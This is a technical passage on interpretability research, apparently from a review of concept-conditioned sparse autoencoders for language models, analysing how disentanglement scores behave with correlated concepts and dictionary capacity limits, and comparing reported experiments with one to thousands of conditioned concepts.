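Suppose an autoencoder has a toxicity latent and an insult latent, and both match their labels on every input. Half the test comments are toxic, half are insults, and the two labels agree on 80% of them. (This ignores, for the moment, that insults are normally a kind of toxic comment.) The toxicity latent alone gives an accuracy of 1, and extra latents add nothing, so the global score is 1. But after removing the toxicity latent, the insult latent still predicts toxicity with an accuracy of 0.8. If no free latent does better, the local score is $2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.4$ and

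$$\text{FMS} = 1 \times \frac{0.4 + 1}{2} = 0.7$$

although nothing is wrong with either latent. More generally, if the labels agree on a share $a$ of a balanced set, where $a$ is at least 0.5, the score of a perfect autoencoder is $1.5 - a$.

An entangled latent can produce the same scores. Suppose the labels are unrelated, but the insult latent has partly learned toxicity and agrees with the toxicity label 80% of the time. Toxicity's local score is again 0.4 and its FMS again 0.7. The insult concept's own score might reveal the problem, because its latent now makes mistakes. If the partial copy of toxicity is in a free latent instead, the insult score won't reveal it.

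The results differ for the other scores. The next table compares the perfect pair with a merged pair, in which both latents respond to the sum of toxicity and insult and are therefore identical. It covers only these two latents and assumes a decision tree for FMS and DCI.

| Score | Separate latents, unrelated labels | Separate latents, 80% agreement | Merged latents, unrelated labels | Merged latents, 80% agreement |
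|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMS | 1 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MIG | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Disentanglement (DCI) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of toxicity latent on insults | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

(For the last row, the merged latents are scaled to run from 0 to 1.)

As the labels become more related, FMS and MIG fall even for perfect latents, while MCC rises even for completely merged latents. The MCC figures follow from a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive: if two factors have correlation $\rho$, each one's correlation with their sum is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. Balanced labels that agree 80% of the time have $\rho = 0.6$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, so does the MCC of the merged pair. Someone who conditioned latents on increasingly related concepts could therefore report a decline using FMS or no problem using MCC, and neither result would have to come from a difference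 in the latents.

DCI disentanglement does well in the table partly because the example is extreme. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with correlated factors, it fell close to zero whenever there was appreciable mixing, so it may not distinguish slight cross-activation from a complete merger. The score also depends on the classifier. They show that when one factor is an exact function of another, a flexible classifier spreads importance over both latents and lowers the score of a perfect representation, while a linear classifier may not.

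When one concept contains another, the distortion lowers the narrower concept's score more, simply because it is narrower. In the invented dataset from earlier, 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and 60 of those are insults. A balanced set for scoring toxicity has the 100 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones. A perfect insult latent predicts toxicity correctly on 160 of the 200, an accuracy of 0.8 again, and toxicity's FMS is 0.7. The balanced set for insult has the 60 insults and 60 of the other 940 comments, of which only two or three will be toxic. A perfect toxicity latent therefore predicts insult with an accuracy of about 0.98, and insult's FMS is only 0.52.

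Something similar may have happened with the real toxicity latent. Its local score was only 0.14, although toxicity was the only conditioned concept in that autoencoder. The second-best latent fires on swear words. That is a reasonable feature for a free latent to learn, but it would lower the toxicity latent's local score because swearing predicts toxicity.

FMS and DCI can also rise as more concepts are added, which could hide a real loss of disentanglement. For example, personal-information labels exclude one another. If half the test words are phone numbers and the rest are divided equally among the $C-1$ other concepts, then after the phone-number latent is removed, a perfect e-mail latent can still be used to predict "phone number" whenever it is off. This correctly classifies every phone number and e-mail address, for an accuracy of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(C-1)}$. A perfect autoencoder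 therefore has an FMS of $1 - \frac{1}{2(C-1)}$, which is 0.5 for two concepts, 0.9 for six and 0.98 for 24. DCI has a similar bias because it divides by $\log C$. A latent used equally for two concepts scores 0 when there are two concepts in total, 0.67 when there are eight and 0.78 when there are 24.

### Testing one concept without the other

Choosing test inputs so that one label no longer predicts the other fixes the problem. In the 80% example, 1,000 comments divide into 400 with both labels, 400 with neither, 100 that are only toxic and 100 that are only insults. Taking 100 from each group makes the labels independent. The insult latent then predicts toxicity no better than chance, and the perfect autoencoder's FMS returns to 1. Each pair of latents now gets the scores in its unrelated column of the table instead of its 80% column, and all four scores clearly separate the two pairs.

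The groups with exactly one label matter most here. A good toxicity latent is on for comments that are only toxic and off for those that are only insults, whereas a merged latent responds equally to both. Computing FMS on those two groups alone would be a mistake, because every comment in them has exactly one of the two labels. An insult latent being off would then predict toxicity perfectly, and the local score would be 0.

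If every insult is toxic, the group of non-toxic insults is empty. The researcher can still check that the insult latent stays off on toxic comments that aren't insults, and that the toxicity latent stays on for them. The invented dataset has 40 such comments. If the insult latent wrongly fires on 10% of them, the standard error is almost five percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from near zero to 20%. Repeating the 40 comments doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so the researcher has to collect more threats and obscenities. *From Isolation to Entanglement* points out that, without further assumptions, no method can be expected to separate two concepts that always occur together, but that even a couple of exceptions make separation possible in theory. Measuring the separation takes many more exceptions.

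Even balanced groups may differ in other ways. Toxic comments without insults might mostly be threats, and might be longer or come from a different website. Klotz and colleagues avoid this with pairs of images that differ in one concept. They had an image generator edit photographs of birds, for instance changing a breast from solid to spotted while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. In a second set, they removed one kind of object from a scene. They first match latents to concepts on ordinary labelled images, then compute

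$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the on/off response of the latents matched to the added concept, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed concept. If every edit switches the "spotted" latents on and the "solid" latents off, the score is 2. A latent that has merely learned what usually accompanies spots won't change, because the edit leaves everything else alone.

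For cross-activation, the more relevant test is whether the latents of other concepts stay unchanged. Klotz and colleagues check this separately and report that they do. The same test would work on text. Deleting the first two words of "You idiot, I'll find you" removes the insult and leaves the threat, so the insult latent should switch off and the toxicity latent should stay on.

### How well the scores agree

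Filus and Pokuciński (2026) observe in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is no consensus on how to measure monosemanticity, and recent comparisons have found plenty of disagreement. As a sanity check, Klotz and colleagues compared trained image autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. FMS hardly distinguished them on bird photographs, though it did on everyday scenes. Another score, MS, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, barely distinguished them on either dataset. Klotz and colleagues' own scores passed the check on both. They averaged FMS over all latents, which they acknowledge it was not designed for, so the result doesn't show that FMS fails for a single conditioned latent. But the FMS formula gives useless latents a value of 0.25, which is a reason to run the same check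 on text.

Filus and Pokuciński show that MS depends heavily on the model used to measure similarity. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, represents almost all images as fairly similar (an average cosine of 0.52, against 0.07 for the image model DINOv3), and MS was highest whenever CLIP was used. Their alternative, TMS, needs neither labels nor a separate model to measure similarity. For pairs of inputs that activate a given latent, it measures the overlap between their sets of active latents, $B$ and $B'$, as $|B \cap B'| / |B \cup B'|$. The correlation between TMS and MS across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3, but was less consistent in those trained on CLIP.

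That agreement helps little with related concepts. Filus and Pokuciński explain that a latent for bird wings scores well because wings appear together with beaks and feathers. By the same reasoning, a latent that merged toxicity and insult would also score well, because the two occur in similar contexts. Label-free scores measure whether a latent's inputs belong together, and inputs from two related concepts also belong together.

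Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors. This is the share of each factor's variance that a predictor using all the latents can explain. It is robust because it is the same whether the latents separate the concepts or mix them, provided that the predictor can undo the mixing, but this also means it can't measure disentanglement.

They also warn that searching many latents for the best match inflates MCC, even if all the latents are noise. They estimate the inflation at roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ latents and $n$ test inputs. With SCAR's 24,576 latents, that is about 0.45 for 100 labelled texts and 0.14 for 1,000. Conditioned latents avoid this problem if the researcher scores each concept on its reserved latent, since there is no search.

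Scores from statistical matching and controlled edits don't always agree either. In Klotz and colleagues' bird experiments, autoencoders whose latents matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. In the everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero when several latents could jointly represent a concept, and negative when each concept had only one latent. *From Isolation to Entanglement* also reports that, in steering, good scores on MCC and DCI did not predict whether changing a latent would affect only its own concept.

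## How many concepts a sparse dictionary can hold

Suppose an autoencoder with 24 conditioned latents shows cross-activation that persists on a test set with balanced labels. One possible explanation is a lack of room, which could refer to any of three limits. Only a limited number of directions fit into $d$ dimensions without much overlap. Only a limited number of latents can be active on one token before the activation no longer determines their values. And training finds only some of the concepts that the dictionary could hold. These limits differ enormously in size, and 24 is small compared with most of them.

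### How many directions fit

In 4096 dimensions, 4096 directions can all be at right angles. The dictionaries of SCAR and G-SAE have 24,576, so some must overlap. The usual measure is the coherence $\mu$, the largest cosine (ignoring sign) between any two decoder directions. The Welch bound gives the smallest value it can have:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}$$

With $d = 4096$ and $m = 24{,}576$, the bound is about 0.014. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for very wide dictionaries. Here that is 0.016, so widening the dictionary further hardly raises the bound.

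Reaching the bound would take a carefully designed dictionary, so random directions are a more realistic comparison. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the standard result that two random directions have a cosine above $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. A dictionary of SCAR's width has about 300 million pairs, and the largest cosine among them should be about 0.10. By the same formula, roughly $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ random directions fit before the largest cosine exceeds $\mu$. That is about 28,000 directions for a $\mu$ of 0.1 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ for 0.2, which is more than a researcher would need.

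Another way to count is to treat the dimensions as a budget that the concepts share. Shi and colleagues give a measure of this from Scherlis and colleagues (2022). If concept $i$ has direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, its capacity is

$$c_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^4}{\sum_j (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A concept at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and the capacities of all concepts together cannot exceed $d$. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, each of the five features has a capacity of 0.4, which uses up both dimensions. In a dictionary of SCAR's size, the average is at most one sixth.

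If toxicity and insult have a cosine of 0.8 and overlap with nothing else, each has a capacity of 0.61, for a total of 1.22, compared with 2 for two unrelated concepts at right angles. Related concepts so take up less of the available capacity, although they are harder to tell apart. Shi and colleagues caution that the measure describes only geometry and does not limit a network's error on its task.

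Elhage and colleagues also studied correlated features. Their small networks put features that tend to occur together at right angles where possible, and side by side where there wasn't room. Features that tend not to occur together ended up in opposite directions. ReLU removes the resulting negative readings as long as the features don't occur together, as in the earlier example of three concepts in a plane. When there was the least room, the networks merged correlated features into one direction and kept only what they had in common.

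Something similar may happen in language models. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions. The overlap helps a decoder in most texts, because each concept makes the other more likely, but it makes "Christmas in July" harder to decode. By the same reasoning, a crowded language model would merge toxicity with insult long before it merged toxicity with Shakespearean style. No autoencoder could separate two completely merged concepts, because the distinction would already be missing from the activation.

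Toy networks of this kind are tiny, and their features are usually equally common. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers up to 10,000 features and finds that the loss falls as their frequencies become more unequal, because the representation adapts to the imbalance. Feature frequencies in language are very unequal, so toy networks with equal frequencies probably make crowding look worse than it is.

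A language model also has to compute its concepts, which takes more dimensions than storing them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews two constructions for computing with overlapping features. One handles roughly $d^{3/2}$ features, and the other close to $d^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 260,000 and 17 million features for a $d$ of 4096. Both figures are far below $10^{17}$ but far above the number of concepts anyone has conditioned.

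### How many latents can be active at once

Overlap matters most when many latents are active together. If two different lists of latent values, each with $k$ nonzero entries, produce the same activation, the correct list can't be identified from the activation alone. The difference between the lists has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the decoder directions weighted by those entries sum to zero. This ambiguity is therefore possible only if some set of $2k$ or fewer decoder directions is linearly dependent.

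*Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) derives an upper limit on $k$ from this. Any $d+1$ directions in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so even the best possible dictionary guarantees a unique list of $k$ values only when $k \le d/2$. With 4096 dimensions, the limit is 2048, which equals SCAR's sparsity budget. Listing 2048 values and their positions takes 4096 numbers, as many as the activation itself contains.

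Checking every set of directions for dependence is impossible in practice, but the coherence gives a simpler test. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the difference between the two lists and $v_i$ its largest entry. The weighted directions add up to zero, so taking the inner product with direction $i$ gives

$$|v_i| = \Big|\sum_{j \ne i} v_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\Big| \;\le\; (2k-1)\,\mu\,|v_i|$$

which is impossible if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. Rearranged, the condition for uniqueness is

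$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

and *Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) reaches the same result through the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) treats it as a condition under which an efficient method, minimising the sum of the absolute values, finds the correct list.

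SCAR's dictionary would satisfy the condition for up to 35 active latents at the Welch bound, but for only 5 with random directions. If a single pair has a cosine of 0.8, the condition holds for just one active latent, even if all the other directions are perfectly arranged. Coherence depends on the most similar pair, so two related concepts can reduce the number of active latents allowed more than thousands of unrelated ones.

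These are worst-case guarantees. They cover every possible combination of latents, including those whose overlaps all add up in the same direction, and the 2015 survey calls the coherence limit too strict in general. In compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, average-case results are much more generous. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, generated synthetic activations from known concepts and varied the number of dimensions. Recovery changed from poor to good at about

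$$d \approx 2k \ln\frac{m}{k}$$

For SCAR's $d$ and $m$, this gives a $k$ of about 535.

| Condition | Dictionary with $d=4096$, $m=24{,}576$ | Most latents active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence guarantee | One pair with cosine 0.8 | 1 |
| Coherence guarantee | Random directions ($\mu \approx 0.10$) | 5 |
| Coherence guarantee | Welch bound ($\mu \approx 0.014$) | 35 |
| Average-case transition | Random directions | about 535 |
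| Uniqueness limit | Every set of 4096 directions independent | 2,048 |

SCAR's budget of 2048 is almost four times the average-case figure. At that budget, recovery would need about 10,200 dimensions, while ProbeSAE's budget of 50 would need only about 620 at the same width. SCAR does not necessarily fail, because $k$ is the number of latents that the autoencoder may use, and the number of concepts present on a token could be much smaller. But a budget this large suggests that many different selections of free latents could reconstruct the same activation about equally well. This ambiguity affects the conditioned latents less, since their labels favour one value over the others.

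### What a linear encoder row can read

The average-case figure applies to methods that solve for each activation's latents separately, by repeatedly correcting an estimate. An autoencoder instead computes all its latents in a single step.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions this requires. If each row points along its concept's own direction, interference from the other active concepts changes a reading by at most $k\mu$. Keeping that interference small for every combination of $k$ concepts takes on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions, and they prove that no other set of linear rows can do much better. If the readings don't have to be linear, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. The lower bound for linear rows also applies when concepts are either present or absent and the rows only have to classify them, which is the task of a conditioned latent. Adding a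 bias and a function such as ReLU does not change that bound much.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare nonlinear and linear recovery in an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A width of 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. Both estimates leave out unknown constants. Applying the factor of 2 from their own experiments raises the nonlinear requirement to about 1,840, still below 4,096.

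But a researcher who conditions 24 concepts does not need to read a million, or to read them in every conceivable combination. Vompa's average-case bound is closer to that situation. It assumes random directions and a fixed set of $k$ active concepts with strengths of at most 1. If there is no other noise, the interference on all $m$ readings stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

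$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The requirement now grows in proportion to $k$, as it does for nonlinear recovery. The logarithm contains $m$ because the bound covers every latent. A researcher who cares only about $C$ conditioned latents can replace $m$ with $C$, and the same argument holds. The next table gives the results for 4096 dimensions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 (halfway between absent and fully present) and a $\delta$ of 1%.

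| Concepts that must be readable | Concepts that may be active at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 |
| 8 | 69 |
| 24 | 60 |
| 240 | 47 |
| 24,576 | 33 |

Increasing the number of concepts from 24 to 240 lowers the tolerance for other active concepts by about a fifth. The number of conditioned concepts has only a logarithmic effect, unlike the number active at once.

SCAR's 2048 active latents are far above every figure in the table, but the count overstates the interference because weak latents contribute very little. For random directions, the variance of the interference is $\sum_j x_j^2/d$, where $x_j$ is the strength of latent $j$. If all 2048 latents had a strength of 1, the standard deviation would be 0.71, and about a quarter of readings would fall on the wrong side of 0.5. If 20 had a strength of 1 and the other 2028 a strength of 0.05, the standard deviation would be 0.08, and hardly any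 readings would fall on the wrong side. The second case is probably more realistic, since Vompa describes the strengths in language models as strongly decaying, with a few very large ones.

The largest workable dictionary also depends on where the threshold is set. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that when few latents are active relative to $d$, this maximum size grows exponentially with $d/k$. For a layer that detects combinations of concepts, placing the threshold midway between "off" and "on" can reduce the maximum from $m$ latents to $m^{1/4}$, because interference reaches the midpoint more often than it reaches a higher threshold. In SCAR and G-SAE, training sets the bias of each conditioned latent, so the label loss can move the threshold away from the midpoint when doing so reduces errors.

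An autoencoder is therefore unlikely to fail at tens of concepts just because there are too many of them. Twenty-four conditioned latents are 0.1% of SCAR's width, and even if all of them were active on one token, they would use about 1% of its sparsity budget. Their directions could all be at right angles, with more than 4,000 dimensions left over. This is an inference from geometry and synthetic data, and it would be weaker for an autoencoder with a small sparsity budget. If scores fell as the number of concepts rose from one to 24, the averaged label loss or the relatedness of the added concepts would be a more plausible explanation.

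The average-case bound ignores relatedness because it assumes random directions, and those of toxicity and insult are presumably not random relative to each other. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.8, extra dimensions would not reduce the cross-talk, and the toxicity row would still have to tilt away from insult. Garg and colleagues show that such tilting can work on a large scale. In one of their constructions, all the concepts share a large common component, and the encoder rows are nearly at right angles to it. Every pair of concepts can then have a cosine of about 0.8 while all of them remain readable. Their guarantee for this case requires about 81 times as many dimensions as for unrelated directions. This figure is from an upper bound and may be far too pessimistic, but here too the overlap between the concepts affects the number of dimensions required much more than the number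 of concepts does.

### The gap between an encoder and the best sparse code

Even when an activation determines its latents uniquely, a one-step encoder may not find them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the amortisation gap as the cost of using a learned encoder instead of solving for the best sparse code of each activation. (Amortisation here means training one function on many inputs so as not to solve each one from scratch.)

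*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder must have such a gap once two or more concepts can be active together and there are more concepts than dimensions. Its example has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two concepts active at once. The possible codes lie on three flat surfaces in three-dimensional space, one for each pair of concepts. The encoder's scores are a linear function of two numbers, so before ReLU they all lie on a single plane. Setting the negative scores to zero cannot turn that plane into the right three surfaces. The proof requires the encoder to recover every possible code exactly, which is more than a conditioned latent has to do.

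One of their experiments resembles conditioning more closely. They generated data from 16 concepts in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained encoders directly on the true values, so every latent in effect had a perfect label. A multilayer perceptron, an encoder with an extra nonlinear layer, still reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the ordinary encoder, so good labels don't close the gap. But this setting is very crowded, with two concepts per dimension and three active concepts for every eight dimensions. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 concepts active at a time.

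*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that poor inference may also be why different autoencoders extract different features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the dictionary. They trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. For example, concept 1 might always occur with concept 2 during training and with concept 3 in the test. An encoder can then learn to detect concept 1 partly from the presence of concept 2. For conditioned latents, the equivalent would be to train on Shakespearean lines that are all harmless and then test on toxic ones.

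Given the true dictionary, an iterative method called FISTA classified the new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. Sparse autoencoders did much worse at recovering the concepts. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained autoencoder's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly helped, because many of the decoder directions were wrong. Learning the dictionary with FISTA instead of an encoder worked well for up to a few hundred concepts. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active in 47 dimensions, a thousand examples were enough to raise its MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. With 5,000 concepts, it also failed, learning directions whose cosine with the true ones was only about 0.25.

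If a conditioned latent's values match its labels, finding its decoder direction is an ordinary regression problem. Only the free latents then require the difficult search for unknown directions. But in a toy example with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that even a fully supervised autoencoder failed on the combination left out of its training data.

The differences look smaller in real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classifiers based on different representations of Gemma 2 2B's activations on eight text-classification datasets. Classifiers using FISTA with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, so they may miss the kind of failure seen in the synthetic data.

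Vompa tested whether extra steps improve reconstruction. With a budget of 32 on Qwen3 4B, another open language model, replacing the activations with a one-step TopK reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, which finds one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before finding the next, raised it by only 0.041. Vompa's own method, which corrects all the latents together, raised it by 0.098 with four steps, but the increase grew with more steps, reaching 0.132 with sixteen. Matching pursuit probably did better because it removes the few very strong latents before they can distort the measurements of weaker ones.

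### Width, training and rare concepts

A free latent for a concept exists only if training finds it. Early work on this question made autoencoders wider. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and found regular scaling laws in width and sparsity, as O'Neill and colleagues recount. Those laws describe how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations, but lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a latent for any given concept.

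*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes autoencoders with up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. A concept was likely to have its own latent once it occurred about once in every $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of latents that ever become active. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them. If the same rule held for a dictionary of SCAR's width, concepts rarer than about one token in 25,000 would usually have no latent, but this is a long extrapolation from a different model and much larger dictionaries.

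Dead latents, which never become active, also waste some of the width. When O'Neill and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,896 latents on GPT-2, 11% of the latents were dead.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that widening the dictionary may add latents for common combinations of concepts before it adds latents for rare concepts. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and often occur together, each at strength 1. With separate latents, a penalty on the sum of the latents' values comes to 2 each time. A single latent for the combination needs a value of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If the pair is common and a third concept is rare, the lower penalty on the pair can outweigh the error from leaving the third out. A fourth latent might then represent the same pair in slightly different proportions, leaving the rare concept still missing.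 Till gives no experiment to show how often this happens.

Conditioning removes this competition for the chosen concepts, since each has its own latent from the start, however rare it is, but each concept then needs enough labelled examples. An encoder row in SCAR has 4096 weights and a bias, so it can usually fit up to about 4,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. With only a few hundred examples, a latent could therefore score perfectly in training without having learned the concept. Doubling the number of concepts may double the labelling work, but it does not increase the number of examples each concept needs.

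Neither a wider dictionary nor labels help if a concept has a shape that the latents cannot isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a ReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that no such boundary separates from the rest. They confirmed this on synthetic clusters, where the best ReLU latents scored poorly on such concepts. They also found that TopK autoencoders reconstruct a concept badly if it occupies more dimensions than the sparsity budget allows. This is unlikely to affect an autoencoder with a budget of 2048 as a whole, but a conditioned concept usually has just one latent. This is one way toxicity could be too complex for a single latent, as Härle and colleagues suspect, even when it is the only concept in the autoencoder.

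## What experiments with more concepts found

Researchers have conditioned anywhere from one concept to several thousand in a single autoencoder, and none reports a number at which disentanglement breaks down. This is limited evidence about the effect of number, because each increase in the number of concepts came with other changes, usually to the data, the model and the score. The closest test of number alone compares about 2,170 concepts with 4,729 on the same kind of images, but the autoencoder with the larger set had no free latents.

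That comparison comes from *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025), whose method, CB-SAE, adds conditioned latents to an autoencoder for CLIP. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) assigned latents to 70 concepts in an autoencoder for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The table lists both among the language-model experiments, ordered by number of concepts.

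| Concepts | System | Subject | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SCAR | One of M-SCAR's concepts | Llama 3 8B | Detection about as good as M-SCAR's |
| 1 | G-SAE | Toxicity | Llama 3 8B | FMS 0.37 |
| 1 | G-SAE | Shakespearean style | Llama 3 8B | FMS 0.57 |
| 6 | AlignSAE | Facts about invented people | GPT-2 | Correct slot most active on 91% of newly phrased questions |
| 8 | M-SCAR | Toxicity, Shakespearean style, six emotions | Llama 3 8B | AUC above 0.90 for the first two |
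| 20 | AlignSAE | Two-step questions | GPT-2 | Correct slot most active at 100% of steps |
| 24 | G-SAE | Personal information | Llama 3 8B | FMS 0.62 from scratch, 0.33 after fine-tuning |
| 70 | SAEmnesia | 20 objects and 50 styles | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Erases the chosen object in 95% of images |
| 91 | AlignSAE | Facts from a public database | GPT-2 | Correct slot most active on 76% of new questions |
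| About 2,170 | CB-SAE | Visual concepts | CLIP | Match with a concept 0.32, against 0.15 in an ordinary autoencoder |

The last column can't show a trend because the measures differ from row to row. The labels are also coarser for toxicity and Shakespearean style than for personal information or AlignSAE's relations.

### One concept and eight

Scores vary a lot even when each autoencoder is trained on only one labelled concept. Härle and colleagues trained separate autoencoders of the same width for toxicity and for Shakespearean style. The best latent detected toxicity with an accuracy of 0.78 and the style with 0.89, and FMS was 0.37 and 0.57. The 0.20 difference in FMS is four times the difference between Shakespearean style and the average of the 24 personal-information concepts. An effect of the number of concepts would therefore have to be large to be distinguishable from the variation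 between individual concepts.

Härle and colleagues report steering results but no FMS for the autoencoder that combined two concepts, toxicity and Shakespearean style.

Srivastava and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well M-SCAR detects its eight concepts. For toxicity, the AUC is the probability that the latent gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. They report AUCs above 0.90 for both toxicity and Shakespearean style, and detection comparable to that of single-concept SCAR models. The seven additional latents therefore seem to have done little harm to the detection of these two concepts.

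Toxicity and Shakespearean style are the easy concepts in the set to keep apart, however, and AUC can miss interference among the six emotions if the comparison texts are poorly chosen. Suppose a joy latent responds equally to all six emotions. Its AUC can be 1 when joyful texts are compared with neutral ones, but it is 0.5 when they are compared with texts expressing the other five emotions.

### Six, twenty and ninety-one relations

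AlignSAE reports the longest series of experiments with one method. With six relations, Yang and colleagues found that the correct slot was the most active on every test question with familiar phrasing and on 91.2% of those with new phrasing. With 20 relations and two-step questions, the correct slot was the most active at every step. They then used 91 relations, with up to 90 entities each, from FB15K, a collection of facts from the public database Freebase. The correct slot was the most active on 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new phrasings or people.

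Some of the errors with 91 relations come from a lack of examples. Accuracy was 95.6% when averaged over relations instead of questions, which gives small relations as much weight as large ones. The two relations that did noticeably worse had only four and six entities. If both had failed completely, they would have lowered the average by 2.2 percentage points.

Accuracy on new questions fell from 91.2% with six concepts to 75.7% with 91, but the correct slot also had to outscore 90 others instead of five. As a rough model, suppose each wrong slot independently has a probability $q$ of exceeding the correct one, so that accuracy is $(1-q)^{C-1}$ for $C$ concepts. The result for six concepts then gives a $q$ of 1.8%, which would put accuracy for 91 concepts at only 19%. The observed 75.7% corresponds to a $q$ of 0.3%, so by this measure any two slots were less likely to be confused in the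 larger set. Real errors are not independent, however. Most of them probably involve a few similar relations, in which case the number of close neighbours matters more than the total number of concepts.

Taking the most active slot also hides weaker cross-activation. An answer to an employer question counts as correct if the employer slot has a value of 8, even if the work-city slot has a value of 3. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how a concept's average activation is spread over the slots. With six concepts, this activation was concentrated on about one slot from the middle layers onwards, which suggests little cross-activation.

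MIG, which compares the two most informative slots for each concept, seems to give a different result. It fell from 0.173 with six concepts to 0.035 with twenty, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the harder choice among 20 relations. But by the definition given earlier, perfect slots for equally common, mutually exclusive concepts should score 0.93 with six concepts and 0.99 with twenty. The six-concept score of 0.173 is therefore strangely low for slots that are right on every familiar question.

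The normalisation could explain it. If the denominator was the entropy of the whole choice among $C$ concepts, instead of the entropy of one yes/no label, the maximum would be

$$\frac{0.602}{\log_2 6} \approx 0.23 \quad\text{with six concepts,}\qquad \frac{0.283}{\log_2 20} \approx 0.065 \quad\text{with twenty,}$$

where the numerators are the information gaps for perfect slots, in bits. Most of the fall would then come from the score itself. The slots would still have done somewhat worse with twenty concepts, at 54% of the maximum compared with 74%.

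We can't attribute even that remaining difference to the number of concepts. Yang and colleagues increased the free latents from 10,000 to 100,000 when they went from six concepts to twenty. The penalty that keeps slots and free latents independent sums over every pair of one slot and one free latent, so the number of pairs rose from 60,000 to 2 million. If its weight stayed the same, the penalty could have become much stronger relative to the other losses. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on each task, so the activations came from different versions of the model.

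The experiment with 91 relations used the same architecture and training procedure as the one with six, apart from the added slots, but its facts and questions were new. The reconstruction error was 0.083, compared with 0.074 for six relations. Whatever caused this small increase, adding 85 slots did not make reconstruction much harder.

### Twenty-four labels, trained in two ways

Härle and colleagues' results for 24 concepts appear to contradict each other. Personal information had the best FMS of their three datasets when they trained G-SAE from scratch, but the worst when they fine-tuned a public autoencoder already trained in the ordinary way.

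The next table gives the results for training from scratch and for fine-tuning. The first figure in each cell is for an autoencoder without labels, and the second is for the conditioned one. In the from-scratch results, both autoencoders were trained on the same dataset. In the fine-tuning results, the first figure is for the public autoencoder before any conditioning, and the second is from 100 passes over the data at the higher of two learning rates.

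| Conditioned concepts | FMS, from scratch | FMS, fine-tuned | Cross-entropy score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (1) | 0.26 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.991 → 0.976 |
| Shakespearean style (1) | 0.28 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.991 → 0.977 |
| Personal information (24) | 0.28 → 0.62 | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.991 → 0.897 |

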